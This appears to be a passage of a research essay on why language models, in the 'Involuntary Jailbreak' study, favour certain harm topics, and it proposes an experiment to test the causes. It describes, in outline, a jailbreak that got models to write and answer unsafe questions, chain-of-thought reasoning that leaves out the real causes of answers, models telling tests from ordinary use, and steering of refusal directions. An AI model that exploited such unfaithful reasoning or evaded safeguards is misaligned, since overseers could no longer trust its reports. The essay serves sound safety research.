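Shared web text can't explain the choice by itself, because the model families that Kwon and Zou studied presumably share much of it and still differed in their most common subjects. Part of the contrast with Guo and colleagues' results comes from how finely each team sorted the texts. Kwon and Zou found 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, whereas Guo and colleagues had 14 topics. Mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects for every family, so the families would have looked more alike if all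 technical subjects had been in a single category.

A shared request can lead even different kinds of models to give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. The average similarity between two models' responses, again measured with embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

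Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since responses to unrelated requests have no subject in common. They instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real agreement remains, but much less than it appeared from the comparison with random pairs.

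This objection matters less for harm topics, because Guo and colleagues counted categories rather than measuring similarity. The time metaphors are a closer parallel, since Schaeffer and colleagues also counted those by content. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of responses from a separate group of 43 open models. A specific request can evidently lead most models to the same answer, whatever they would write about unprompted, but only if they already associate the request with that answer. Poets compared time to a river long before chatbots existed, but lists of questions that a chatbot should refuse are much newer, and AI developers wrote many of them.

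Developers who use similar lists of harms in safety training would teach their models similar examples of refused questions, and so would developers who train on the outputs of another company's model. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes of the agreement they found, but didn't test either. The companies that make Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 haven't published their safety data, but if the two sets turned out to be very different, reproduction could not easily explain why the two models' charts look alike.

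The shared request is the best supported of the three causes, but it doesn't explain where the models learned what a refused question looks like. They could have learned this from safety data, web text, or both.

### How post-training narrows a choice

Post-training can also change a model's choices without safety data. Tuned models often give only a few typical answers where a base model would give many, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

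*From Simulation to Enaction* shows that tuning also concentrates choices that have nothing to do with harm. Its eight prompts each asked a model to think of something, such as a food, a sport or a philosopher, and explain why it was interesting. On every prompt, the tuned model named fewer different topics than the base model and gave its most common one more often. If tuning had no effect on how concentrated the choices were, the chance of all eight going in this direction would be 1 in 256.

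The narrowing is strongest when the model writes as the assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which is zero when one token has all the probability. For a tuned Llama model, the median entropy was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies and 1.74 in ordinary web text. Users normally ask the questions in a chat, but Guo and colleagues had the assistant write them in its reply, where the narrowing is strongest.

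The narrowing can be extreme even when the prompt asks for a uniform choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that tuned models given such prompts chose the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favored option's score was over 14 nats ahead, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

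Models don't always lose variety at the same stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning when the training responses came from only two other models. When the responses came from a broader range of sources, the sharpest drop came during preference optimization. The data therefore matter as well as the method, and although mode collapse is common, developers can limit it through their choice of data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can start out with too much variety as well as too little, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both.

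### From a small lead to a large one

Mode collapse might explain why the leading harm topic leads by so much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate responses to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \varepsilon$$

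where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability the base model gives it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favor responses the base model finds likely.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses in a public dataset, using only pairs in which both responses had the same correctness rating. Raters considered the more typical response more helpful, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Some of this may be a preference for clear writing, which correctness ratings might not capture and to which a base model may assign higher probability. That would make the preference less of a bias, but it would have the same effect on training.

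Preference training typically maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the reward above (without the noise) gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

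When several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. If one was twice as likely as another in the base model, it becomes $2^\gamma$ times as likely after training, or eight times when $\gamma$ is 3.

Sharpening would need a $\gamma$ of about 7 to turn the web's ratio of crime to self-harm, at most about 1.7 to 1, into GPT-4.1's ratio of at least 40 to 1. In the finer list of harms that Ma and colleagues used, 17 subcategories belong roughly to non-violent crime and three to self-harm. If a model started from that 17-to-3 ratio instead, perhaps because a developer wrote the same number of safety prompts for each subcategory, a $\gamma$ of about 2.1 would be enough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right $\gamma$ for GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, so their $\alpha$ can't be used directly in the formula for a whole response.

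The typicality bias formula predicts that when the options are equally good, a tuned model's favorite will be its base model's favorite. One "random" number is as good as another, but in Ansari's results the base model didn't predict which number the tuned model would favor, so typicality bias can't be the whole cause of mode collapse.

The other problem is that the formula applies to individual responses, while the charts count topics. Suppose a base model writes about fraud half the time, spread evenly over 100 different questions, and asks one stock question about a bomb 10% of the time. With a $\gamma$ of 2, each fraud question gets a weight of 0.005², which adds up to 0.0025 for all 100, while the bomb question gets 0.1², or 0.01. The model now writes about the bomb four times as often as about fraud, although it started out writing about fraud five times as often as about the bomb.

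Sharpening therefore favors topics with a well-known example over topics with many different examples. This could explain why indiscriminate weapons came second despite being a narrow category. It is harder to explain why non-violent crime came first, unless that category has several well-known examples. It may well have them, since money laundering, phishing and methamphetamine were among the five outputs that Guo and colleagues printed.

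Asking for ten questions at once also matters. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five separate times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same pun on "mugged" every time. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that a model asked for a list gives a typical list, whose items differ from one another. On this view, a model that wrote ten refused questions would give much the same mix every time. If that mix has no question about elections, the topic could be missing from all 93 of Grok 4's successful lists without any training against it.

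Tuned models can still produce the rarer options. Zhang and colleagues increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by asking models for several responses along with their probabilities. Guo and colleagues got material on the scarce topics when they named them, as one would expect if mode collapse had made those topics rare.

### Which harms are in the safety data?

A direct test of whether a model reproduces the topics in its safety data would compare how often each topic appears in that data with how often the model chooses it. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison. Barbero and colleagues matched OLMo 2's outputs to its post-training data but did not divide either by type of harm, and the data for the models that Guo and colleagues highlight is private.

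If refused prompts in training explain the choice of topic, self-harm must be much rarer among them than non-violent crime. Suppose a model was trained on 10,000 refused prompts, half of them about non-violent crime, and picked topics in the same proportions. To match GPT-4.1's choices, at most 125 of the prompts could be about self-harm. If mode collapse also squared the ratio between the two topics, the limit would rise to about 790. Either limit would be easy to check in a public dataset.

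Developers take self-harm seriously and surely train their models on it, but their safety data could still contain few plain refusals on the topic, because a good response to someone in distress is usually supportive and includes a helpline number. Elections may be similar, since a model can answer many questions about voting by pointing to an official source. This explanation works less well for sex crimes, which were absent from Claude Opus 4.1's outputs, because models presumably do refuse requests for help with those outright.

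Weapons and drugs are easier to explain as topics the model repeats from its post-training data. They are standard examples of what an assistant shouldn't help with, and a developer may include many versions of them because the harm could be severe. But this is a guess about the data, and one could invent a similar explanation for almost any topic that models picked most often.

### Did training suppress the missing topics?

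Preference training could explain the missing topics by suppressing them, whether or not they are typical harms. It lowers the probability of unsafe text in the assistant's replies, and Guo and colleagues had the assistant write the questions as well as the answers. A model that had learned not to write about self-harm in its replies might also avoid inventing a question about it.

If safety training is why GPT-4.1 rarely chose self-harm, it should also have made the model reluctant to answer questions about self-harm. An even choice among 14 topics would give self-harm odds of 1 to 13, but GPT-4.1 chose it only about once in 670 questions, so something lowered the odds by a factor of about 50. If training lowered the odds of answering by the same factor, a model that would otherwise answer 95% of self-harm questions would answer a little over a quarter of them. But when Guo and colleagues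 named self-harm, 67% of GPT-4.1's answers counted as unsafe material on the topic.

The suppression explanation fits Grok 4 even less well, because the model wrote unsafe material more readily when the request named elections than when the request named no topic.

These comparisons assume that suppression affects questions and answers equally, and that naming a topic doesn't change a model's willingness to write about it. Suppression is most plausible for Claude Opus 4.1, whose rate for sex crimes was only 27%, about what the calculation for GPT-4.1 would predict if training had suppressed both the choice and the answer. For the other two models, reproduction and mode collapse better explain why the topics were missing.

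### Safety data before post-training

Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly add the kind of data once reserved for post-training to earlier stages of training. Examples include the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining and Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues. A base model may therefore have learned what a refused question looks like, and how to refuse one, before post-training begins. This makes it harder to tell what post-training adds by comparing a base model with its tuned version.

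Ordinary web text may have a similar effect, since people post their conversations with chatbots online. One of the repetitive texts that Kwon and Zou collected from DeepSeek is formatted as a shared chat log, with one speaker labeled as a human and the other as GPT. They couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had memorized the conversation or made it up.

Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe responses to only 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Some of the remaining 61% may have been failures to answer rather than refusals, but the base model can't serve as a baseline with no safety behavior. If a base model like this one chose the same harm topics as its tuned version, the choice could still come from safety data used before post-training. Filters that remove harmful pages before pretraining could also affect the choice, because they too reflect a developer's view of which harms matter.

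Some effects of post-training are easy to see in Olmo 3, even though its midtraining included instruction data. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that the 32-billion-parameter base model was no more certain when it read its own text than when it read text by other models. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain when it read its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference training then extended this difference to text outside that turn. If the choice of harm topics changed as clearly between stages, the change would also be visible despite the mixed data.

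## Does the choice reveal the model's internal reasoning?

Guo and colleagues asked whether the chosen topics reflect the models' "internal reasoning", which happens while a model responds, after training has shaped it. They didn't define the phrase, and it can mean three things. One is the written reasoning that many newer models produce before their answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Another is the hidden computation that leads from a request to a topic. The phrase could also mean an evaluation, in which the model represents some topics as better or worse than others and this affects which one it picks.

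Every output comes from a model's hidden computation, so explaining a choice by that computation doesn't rule out the other explanations. If a model writes about fraud because fraud was common in its training text, something inside the model has to represent that frequency. For example, Liu, Arora and colleagues found a direction that yields each token's overall frequency. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for something similar in word pairs such as "salt and pepper", testing whether a model's internal states encode how strongly a body of text favors one order and whether editing those states changes the order the model prefers. Frequency and internal computation would then be two parts of one explanation. An account of the hidden computation competes with the other explanations only if it names a mechanism that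 moves the choice away from what the training data would predict.

A model may settle on a topic before it writes the first word. *From Simulation to Enaction* tested this by placing the opening of an answer about one topic after an open prompt such as "Think of a food". The tuned model was less certain about the rest of the text than when the same opening followed a prompt that named the topic, even though the model itself had written the opening. This fits the idea that the model had already settled on another food, but the test isn't decisive, because naming the topic probably makes the rest easier to predict anyway. The timing also doesn't explain the choice, since a model could settle early on fraud because of web text, safety data or a preference.

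An evaluation, by contrast, would affect the choice even between two topics equally common in the training text. Post-training could have produced that evaluation, so evaluation and post-training can both explain the choice. Post-training could also produce the same choices without any evaluation, through mode collapse or by teaching the model stock examples.

### Recognizing harm

*Involuntary Jailbreak* reports that, for some models, the number of their own questions they labeled unsafe roughly matched the number of their responses that Llama Guard 4 flagged. Guo and colleagues infer that these models recognize which questions are unsafe and answer them anyway.

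The request asked for the labels, so a model could have supplied them by following the format without judging the questions. Labeling them correctly wasn't trivial, since GPT-4.1-mini tended to confuse the harmless questions with the unsafe ones, and recognizing the difference is a reasonable explanation for the models that got it right. But this can't explain why a model picks one harmful topic over another, because every harmful topic gets the same label. If a model recognizes both money laundering and election fraud as things to refuse, that gives it no reason to write about one constantly and the other never.

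Guo and colleagues also showed their request to one leading model, which they don't name, and asked what it thought. The reply described the request as a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. They chose the word "involuntary" because of such behavior. However, this single reply to a separate question shows only that the model could analyze the request when asked, not that models do the same analysis while complying. The part of the reply printed in the paper doesn't discuss the choice of topic.

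*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models recognize harm. The researchers studied three small open models using their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. They averaged the activations at the end of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and instructions that lie further along it are more like the harmful ones. They found a separate direction for refusal at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn.

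To check that the two directions do different things, they added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and shifted the models' activations along one direction or the other. The models answered yes when shifted along the harmfulness direction but still answered no when shifted along the refusal direction. At the end of the user's text, the activations for harmful instructions that the models had accepted also mostly resembled those for harmful instructions they had refused. So models of this size, at least, can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out, as Guo and colleagues supposed.

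The harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. A signal that affects every harm equally wouldn't change how often the model picks each one relative to the others, so the harmfulness directions are a better place to look for a cause of topic choice. But Zhao and colleagues supplied all the instructions, so their results concern how a model represents a topic that someone else has chosen. A model has to distinguish fraud from self-harm to prefer one, but it also needs that distinction to write sensibly about either, so the different directions don't show that it prefers one.

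### Written reasoning

Guo and colleagues report no written reasoning about the choice of topic, and some of their models, such as GPT-4.1, don't normally write any. A newer model that does might explain that it chose fraud because fraud is a clear case of something an assistant should refuse. This explanation would be useful evidence only if the reasons models write down usually match the causes of what they do.

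A model's written reasoning often doesn't match its internal reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in their prompts and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in this study and an earlier one by Turpin and colleagues, models frequently based their answer on the hint and left it out of their reasoning. The wording of a request could influence a model's choice of topic in the same way, and the written reasoning might never mention it.

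Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem on standard tests without them. One sign is that a model changes its argument to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

A model's written reasoning may be an especially poor guide to why it chose a topic. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that a model can keep writing reasoning long after its answer is fixed. A model needs very little reasoning to come up with a question that a chatbot would refuse, so it could choose fraud immediately and write the justification afterwards.

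*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) sorted the written reasoning of three models on a task that required them to stay faithful to a given source. In 65.1% of cases, and in 96.7% of those on safety and social subjects, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while its reasoning discussed only the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%.

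The paper concludes that different mechanisms produced the same unfaithful behavior in Claude and GPT-4o. The written reasoning alone can't establish this, because GPT-4o may have made the same judgment about the source without writing it down. Similarly, if one model explains that self-harm is too sensitive and another writes about fraud without explanation, the second may have avoided self-harm for the same reason.

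It is also hard to find out how reliable most models' reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, though Anthropic and OpenAI report some.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects an answer by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it. For topic choice, researchers could replace "fraud" with "elections" in the reasoning and see whether the model then writes a question about elections. If it does, the reasoning affects the choice, but the test would not show why the model's original reasoning arrived at fraud.

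### Can a model predict its own choices?

A model's answers about what it would do are easier to check than its answers about why. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to answer questions about its own behavior, such as whether its response to a given prompt would be an even number. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Then they asked both models how the first would behave on sets of prompts that neither had trained on. If both relied only on the training examples, the first should have had no consistent advantage.

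After training, each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

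Binder and colleagues also tested something close to predicting topic shares. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behavior. A model trained on another model's behavior had an error of 21.3 points. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answers, not how often the others occurred.

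Someone could run the same test on harm topics. Both models would learn about the first model's choices on other open-ended requests, then predict its topic shares when it is asked for refused questions. However, the models Guo and colleagues tested mostly chose the same topics, so a second model could predict the first one's shares quite well just by describing its own choices. The test would therefore need models whose choices differ, perhaps including one from the Gemini family, which covered a wider range of topics.

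If the first model's predictions were still more accurate, it would have information about its own tendencies that its recorded behavior doesn't contain. That would be a reason to take its predictions seriously, and they might be an easy way to find topics it neglects. But it wouldn't show that the model evaluates topics. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. Such a simulation would reproduce a habit learned from web text just as well as it would a preference.

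*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model can merely because the two had different training data or learn differently. Binder and colleagues partly answer this objection. They changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training that included no questions about itself, and it predicted its new behavior more accurately (35.4%) than its old behavior (21.7%). But their method failed on long outputs. Models did no better than simple guessing when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. A reply with ten questions and answers is also long, so it would be better to ask about the topic of a single question.

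Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word, added them while the model answered an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, Anthropic's production models made no false reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that without such controls, a model that always claims to notice something would score as well as one that really does. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false positives, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training.

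So models have some access to their internal states, but it fails most of the time. Another of Lindsey's experiments gives a more specific reason to doubt a model's explanation of its choice. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey had also added the activations for that word at an earlier point, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason. Similarly, a model asked why it wrote about money laundering could be right that it was inclined toward the topic but wrong about the cause.

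### Changing something inside the model

Researchers can test whether an internal feature affects the choice of topic with a causal intervention, in which they change only that feature and see whether the topic changes. They usually find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the feature, add or subtract some amount of it as the model runs, and compare the results with those for a random direction of the same strength.

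Finding a feature that is active when a model writes about fraud doesn't show that the feature caused the model to choose fraud, because the activity could be a result of the choice. Even a feature that is present before the choice may have little effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell from the activations of six models whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the presence of this information didn't necessarily predict whether a model would mention it or how strongly it would affect the output.

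*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic by Gurnee and colleagues, describes the intervention most like the one needed for harm topics. The researchers computed a direction in the model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. A small change along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to say "soccer", now or later, than the same change along any other direction, on average over a thousand varied prompts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in its activations, it answered rugby.

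They repeated this with fourteen harmless categories, including countries and animals, always swapping in an item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials, though it may have become the model's actual answer less often. They also split the model's fuller representation of each item into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping that part worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

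Before Claude wrote the word, its choice therefore existed in a form that researchers could read and alter. The experiment doesn't show why Claude favored soccer. The word directions are designed to make a model say particular words, so swapping them would work the same way whether the choice of soccer came from frequency, post-training or a preference.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) changed which number a model chose by setting a single neuron to zero, but they write that their results don't establish the origin of the model's natural preference. When asked for a number between 1 and 40, the small model Qwen3-4B normally chose 17 in 2% of its answers. With the neuron set to zero, it chose 17 in 77%, on wordings that they hadn't used to find the neuron. Among 100 random neurons, the largest increase in the probability of 17 was 0.003. Huang and Liu found no suitable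 neuron in two larger models.

Testing whether a model evaluates topics requires changing how favorably it represents a topic, not just which topic it represents. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to score several thousand tasks. They then found a direction in its activations that predicted the scores of new tasks (a correlation of 0.87) and of tasks on topics they had left out (0.83). The model chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted this direction from the activations on its text and added it to those on the other task's text, and about 99% of the time when they did the reverse. A random direction had no effect.

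Harmless tasks normally scored higher on this direction than harmful ones on the same subject, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The direction is the best evidence so far that something like an evaluation can drive a model's choices. But Gilg and colleagues supplied both tasks in each pair, and they compared harmful tasks with harmless ones, not one harm with another.

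If models extended this preference to the choice among harms, they would presumably favor the mildest. That would explain why non-violent crime comes first, but not why indiscriminate weapons come second, since a model that avoided the worst subjects would be unlikely to write about bombs more often than copyright infringement. A preference for the gravest harms doesn't fit either, because it wouldn't put phishing and money laundering first. Models might instead rate questions by how clearly they deserve a refusal, which would explain why both topics rank high. But that is a judgment of how well a question fits the request, and a model could have learned it from web text or safety data without representing any harm as better than another.

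An intervention could measure how much an evaluation contributes. Let $u_k$ be how favorably the model represents topic $k$, and $\eta$ how much this affects its choice. Then the ratio between the chances of choosing two topics is

$$\frac{c_k}{c_j} = F_{kj}\, e^{\eta\,(u_k-u_j)}$$

where $F_{kj}$ stands for everything else, including familiarity. Suppose that a model chooses non-violent crime 40 times as often as self-harm, and a researcher adjusts its activations until it represents the two equally favorably. If the ratio falls to 4, the evaluation was responsible for a factor of 10. If the ratio stays at 40, the evaluation had no effect on the choice, however closely it correlated with the topic shares. The researcher would have to count every question the model wrote, since Gilg and colleagues found that the same direction also affects refusals.

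Nobody appears to have published an intervention of this kind on freely chosen harm topics. Outsiders could try one only on open models such as DeepSeek R1, because it requires access to the activations. Gurnee and colleagues' method would also need adapting, because in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, such as "fraud", and many relevant concepts, such as "money laundering", take more than one.

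## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

The charts in *Involuntary Jailbreak* fit several explanations, and more charts of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart, partly because the suspected causes are correlated. Real events shape text, and both shape safety data. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* also found that offenses that carry short sentences make up the vast majority of real crimes, and that models were less safe on them. A high count for such offenses could therefore come from how often they happen, how often people write about them, or how weakly models refuse to help with them.

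Fourteen topics are also too few to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a regression, with all quantities on a log scale, explains each topic's share by its frequency in text, in safety data and in the world. Suppose half the variation in each frequency can be predicted from the other two, and the unexplained scatter is as large as the spread of each frequency. With 14 topics, the 95% confidence interval for each effect is the estimate plus or minus about 0.87, where an effect of 1 means that the share is proportional to the frequency. An estimate of 0.5 would therefore be consistent with both no effect and full proportionality. With 300 topics, the interval narrows to plus or minus about 0.16.

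Finally, hardly anyone can count what is in the tested models' training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 fully open releases disclosed enough for outsiders to reproduce the pretraining data, but none of the 27 that share their weights and little else did. Waiting for better disclosure may not help, since newer releases scored lower than their predecessors in 11 of 24 comparisons and higher in only six.

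An experiment could avoid all three problems, though nobody appears to have run one. The design here is a proposal, and a pilot would probably change its numbers.

### Choosing the models

Olmo 3 is the most convenient model to start with. Ettinger and colleagues released its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the actual tokens it trained on at each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that three lines of post-training start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. One produces a model that reasons at length, another produces a conversational model, and the third applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore hold pretraining fixed and vary the post-training.

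Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family with 8 and 70 billion parameters, would be a good second choice. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, along with the fine-tuning data and preference pairs. The training data excludes websites that had opted out of crawling, even from older copies of the web. Many news publishers opt out, so Apertus may have been trained on less crime reporting than Olmo. If the counts confirm this, comparing the two models would be a natural test, because their training text differs while the world it describes is the same.

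Marin, which began at Stanford University, is unusually open. It shares its discussions and failed experiments as well as its code, weights and data sources, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Its 67-billion-parameter model Snowball came out in October 2026, and Feuer writes in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that all the information needed to reproduce it is public. The project also has a model eight times as large, whose pretraining was due to end on December 1, 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). A further replication could use the 16-billion-parameter model described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), with checkpoints from every major stage.

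### Asking for titles only

Researchers would ask each model to name, in a few words, one subject that an AI assistant should decline to help with. The reply would contain no detailed question and no answer, so it wouldn't be dangerous, and the experiment wouldn't need to get past any safeguard. The experiment would also measure the model's choice of subject directly, whereas the published counts also depend on the model's willingness to answer and the classifier's errors. Some models may decline even to name a subject, and the researchers should record how often this happens.

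Sampling one title per conversation keeps the draws independent. A topic with a true share of 1 in 1,000 would appear about 100 times in 100,000 titles, enough to estimate its share to within about 10% (one standard error). At ten tokens a title, 100,000 titles require only a million tokens of output per model.

The wording of the request should vary, perhaps over 40 versions. Some would ask what an assistant refuses, others what is illegal, what does the most damage or what happens most often. The last kind would help test the real-world explanation. A model's choices might match crime figures when the request is about how common harms are, but not when it is about refusals. That would mean the model has learned the figures but doesn't use them to choose a topic when asked about refusals.

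Base models need a sentence to complete, such as "Chatbots won't help with". The tuned models should complete the same sentences without a chat template and then answer the requests with the template. Otherwise a difference between base and tuned models could be due to the template.

A model might readily name self-harm as a subject but never choose to write about it. The researchers should therefore first give the request to DeepSeek R1, an open model that Guo and colleagues tested, and sort its titles into the original 14 topics. If the result looks nothing like the published chart, the experiment measures something else and the request needs rewording.

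### Sorting and counting

Llama Guard 4 puts money laundering, burglary and phishing in one category, but a list of about 300 topics would separate them. Most of the list has to come from sources other than the models, such as criminal codes, public health statistics and companies' usage policies. A list made from the models' own titles would leave out every topic that is common in text but that models never choose. Those topics are the strongest evidence against the frequency explanation, so leaving them out would make that explanation look better than it is.

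Each topic then needs three counts.

**Pretraining text.** Islam and Zaman found that only three of the 14 fully open releases adequately described what subjects their text covers, so researchers would have to count for themselves. Several tools make this possible:

- Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a search index that returns the number of documents containing a phrase. It also accepts combinations, so one can count the documents that contain both "art forgery" and "I can't help with". That comes close to the conditional frequency that pretraining gives a model reason to copy.
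- Infini-gram counts phrases of any length. It keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to one another, and the program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list. For 5.9 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 halvings for each end.
- WebOrganizer uses classifiers to sort web pages by subject and by format. Its couple of dozen subjects are too broad for this purpose, but the formats can separate news articles from forum threads and lists of questions.
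- OLMoTrace takes a model's output and finds long passages of it that occur word for word in the training data. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its developers as saying that it does this in real time. It is of limited use for titles, because "money laundering" will match an enormous number of pages and the match doesn't show which of them mattered. It could show whether longer outputs are stock questions copied from a few sources.

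None of these tools can identify a page's topic. A researcher could search for pages by phrase, have a language model label a random few hundred per topic, and multiply the number of pages found by the fraction that are about the topic. Labeling a separate random sample of all pages would show how many relevant pages the phrase search misses. The count should cover the text used to train the model, because the Olmo 3 team repeated some documents from its larger pool of material and left others out.

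Counting the topics in the safety data is a much smaller job than counting them in the pretraining text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training data has 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of its pretraining text. A language model could find the refusals and label each refused prompt with a topic, and people could check a sample. The count should include refusals in the midtraining data.

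Safety classifiers are a poor substitute for this labeling. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that most of the examples Llama Guard flagged in two widely used post-training datasets looked harmless. It labeled one exchange as non-violent crime only because the exchange touched on gambling. Such errors would inflate the count for the topic being studied.

Official figures and victim surveys show how common many crimes and injuries are in the real world, but topics without a usable figure would have to be left out of this part of the analysis. Requests to chatbots should be measured separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that the harmful requests it drew from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation, whereas the models that Guo and colleagues tested favored non-violent crime and weapons. This mismatch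 is evidence against the idea that models choose what people ask for, although the conversations date from 2023 and the users of a free demonstration site aren't typical.

### The regression

For topic $k$, model $m$ and prompt wording $p$, let $T_{km}$ be the count in the model's pretraining text, $n_{km}$ the number of refused prompts in its safety data, and $W_k$ the real-world frequency. The regression is

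$$\log \text{share}_{kmp} = \mu_m + \pi_p + \beta \log T_{km} + \theta \log n_{km} + \gamma \log W_k + u_k + \varepsilon_{kmp}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of text when the other two frequencies stay the same. If it is 1, doubling the text about a topic doubles how often the model picks it relative to other topics. If it is 0, text has no effect, and if it is above 1, the model exaggerates the proportions of its text, as it would under mode collapse. As in the earlier formulas, $\theta$ is positive if models reproduce the topics in their safety data and negative if training suppresses them, and $\gamma$ is the separate effect of a topic's frequency in the world.

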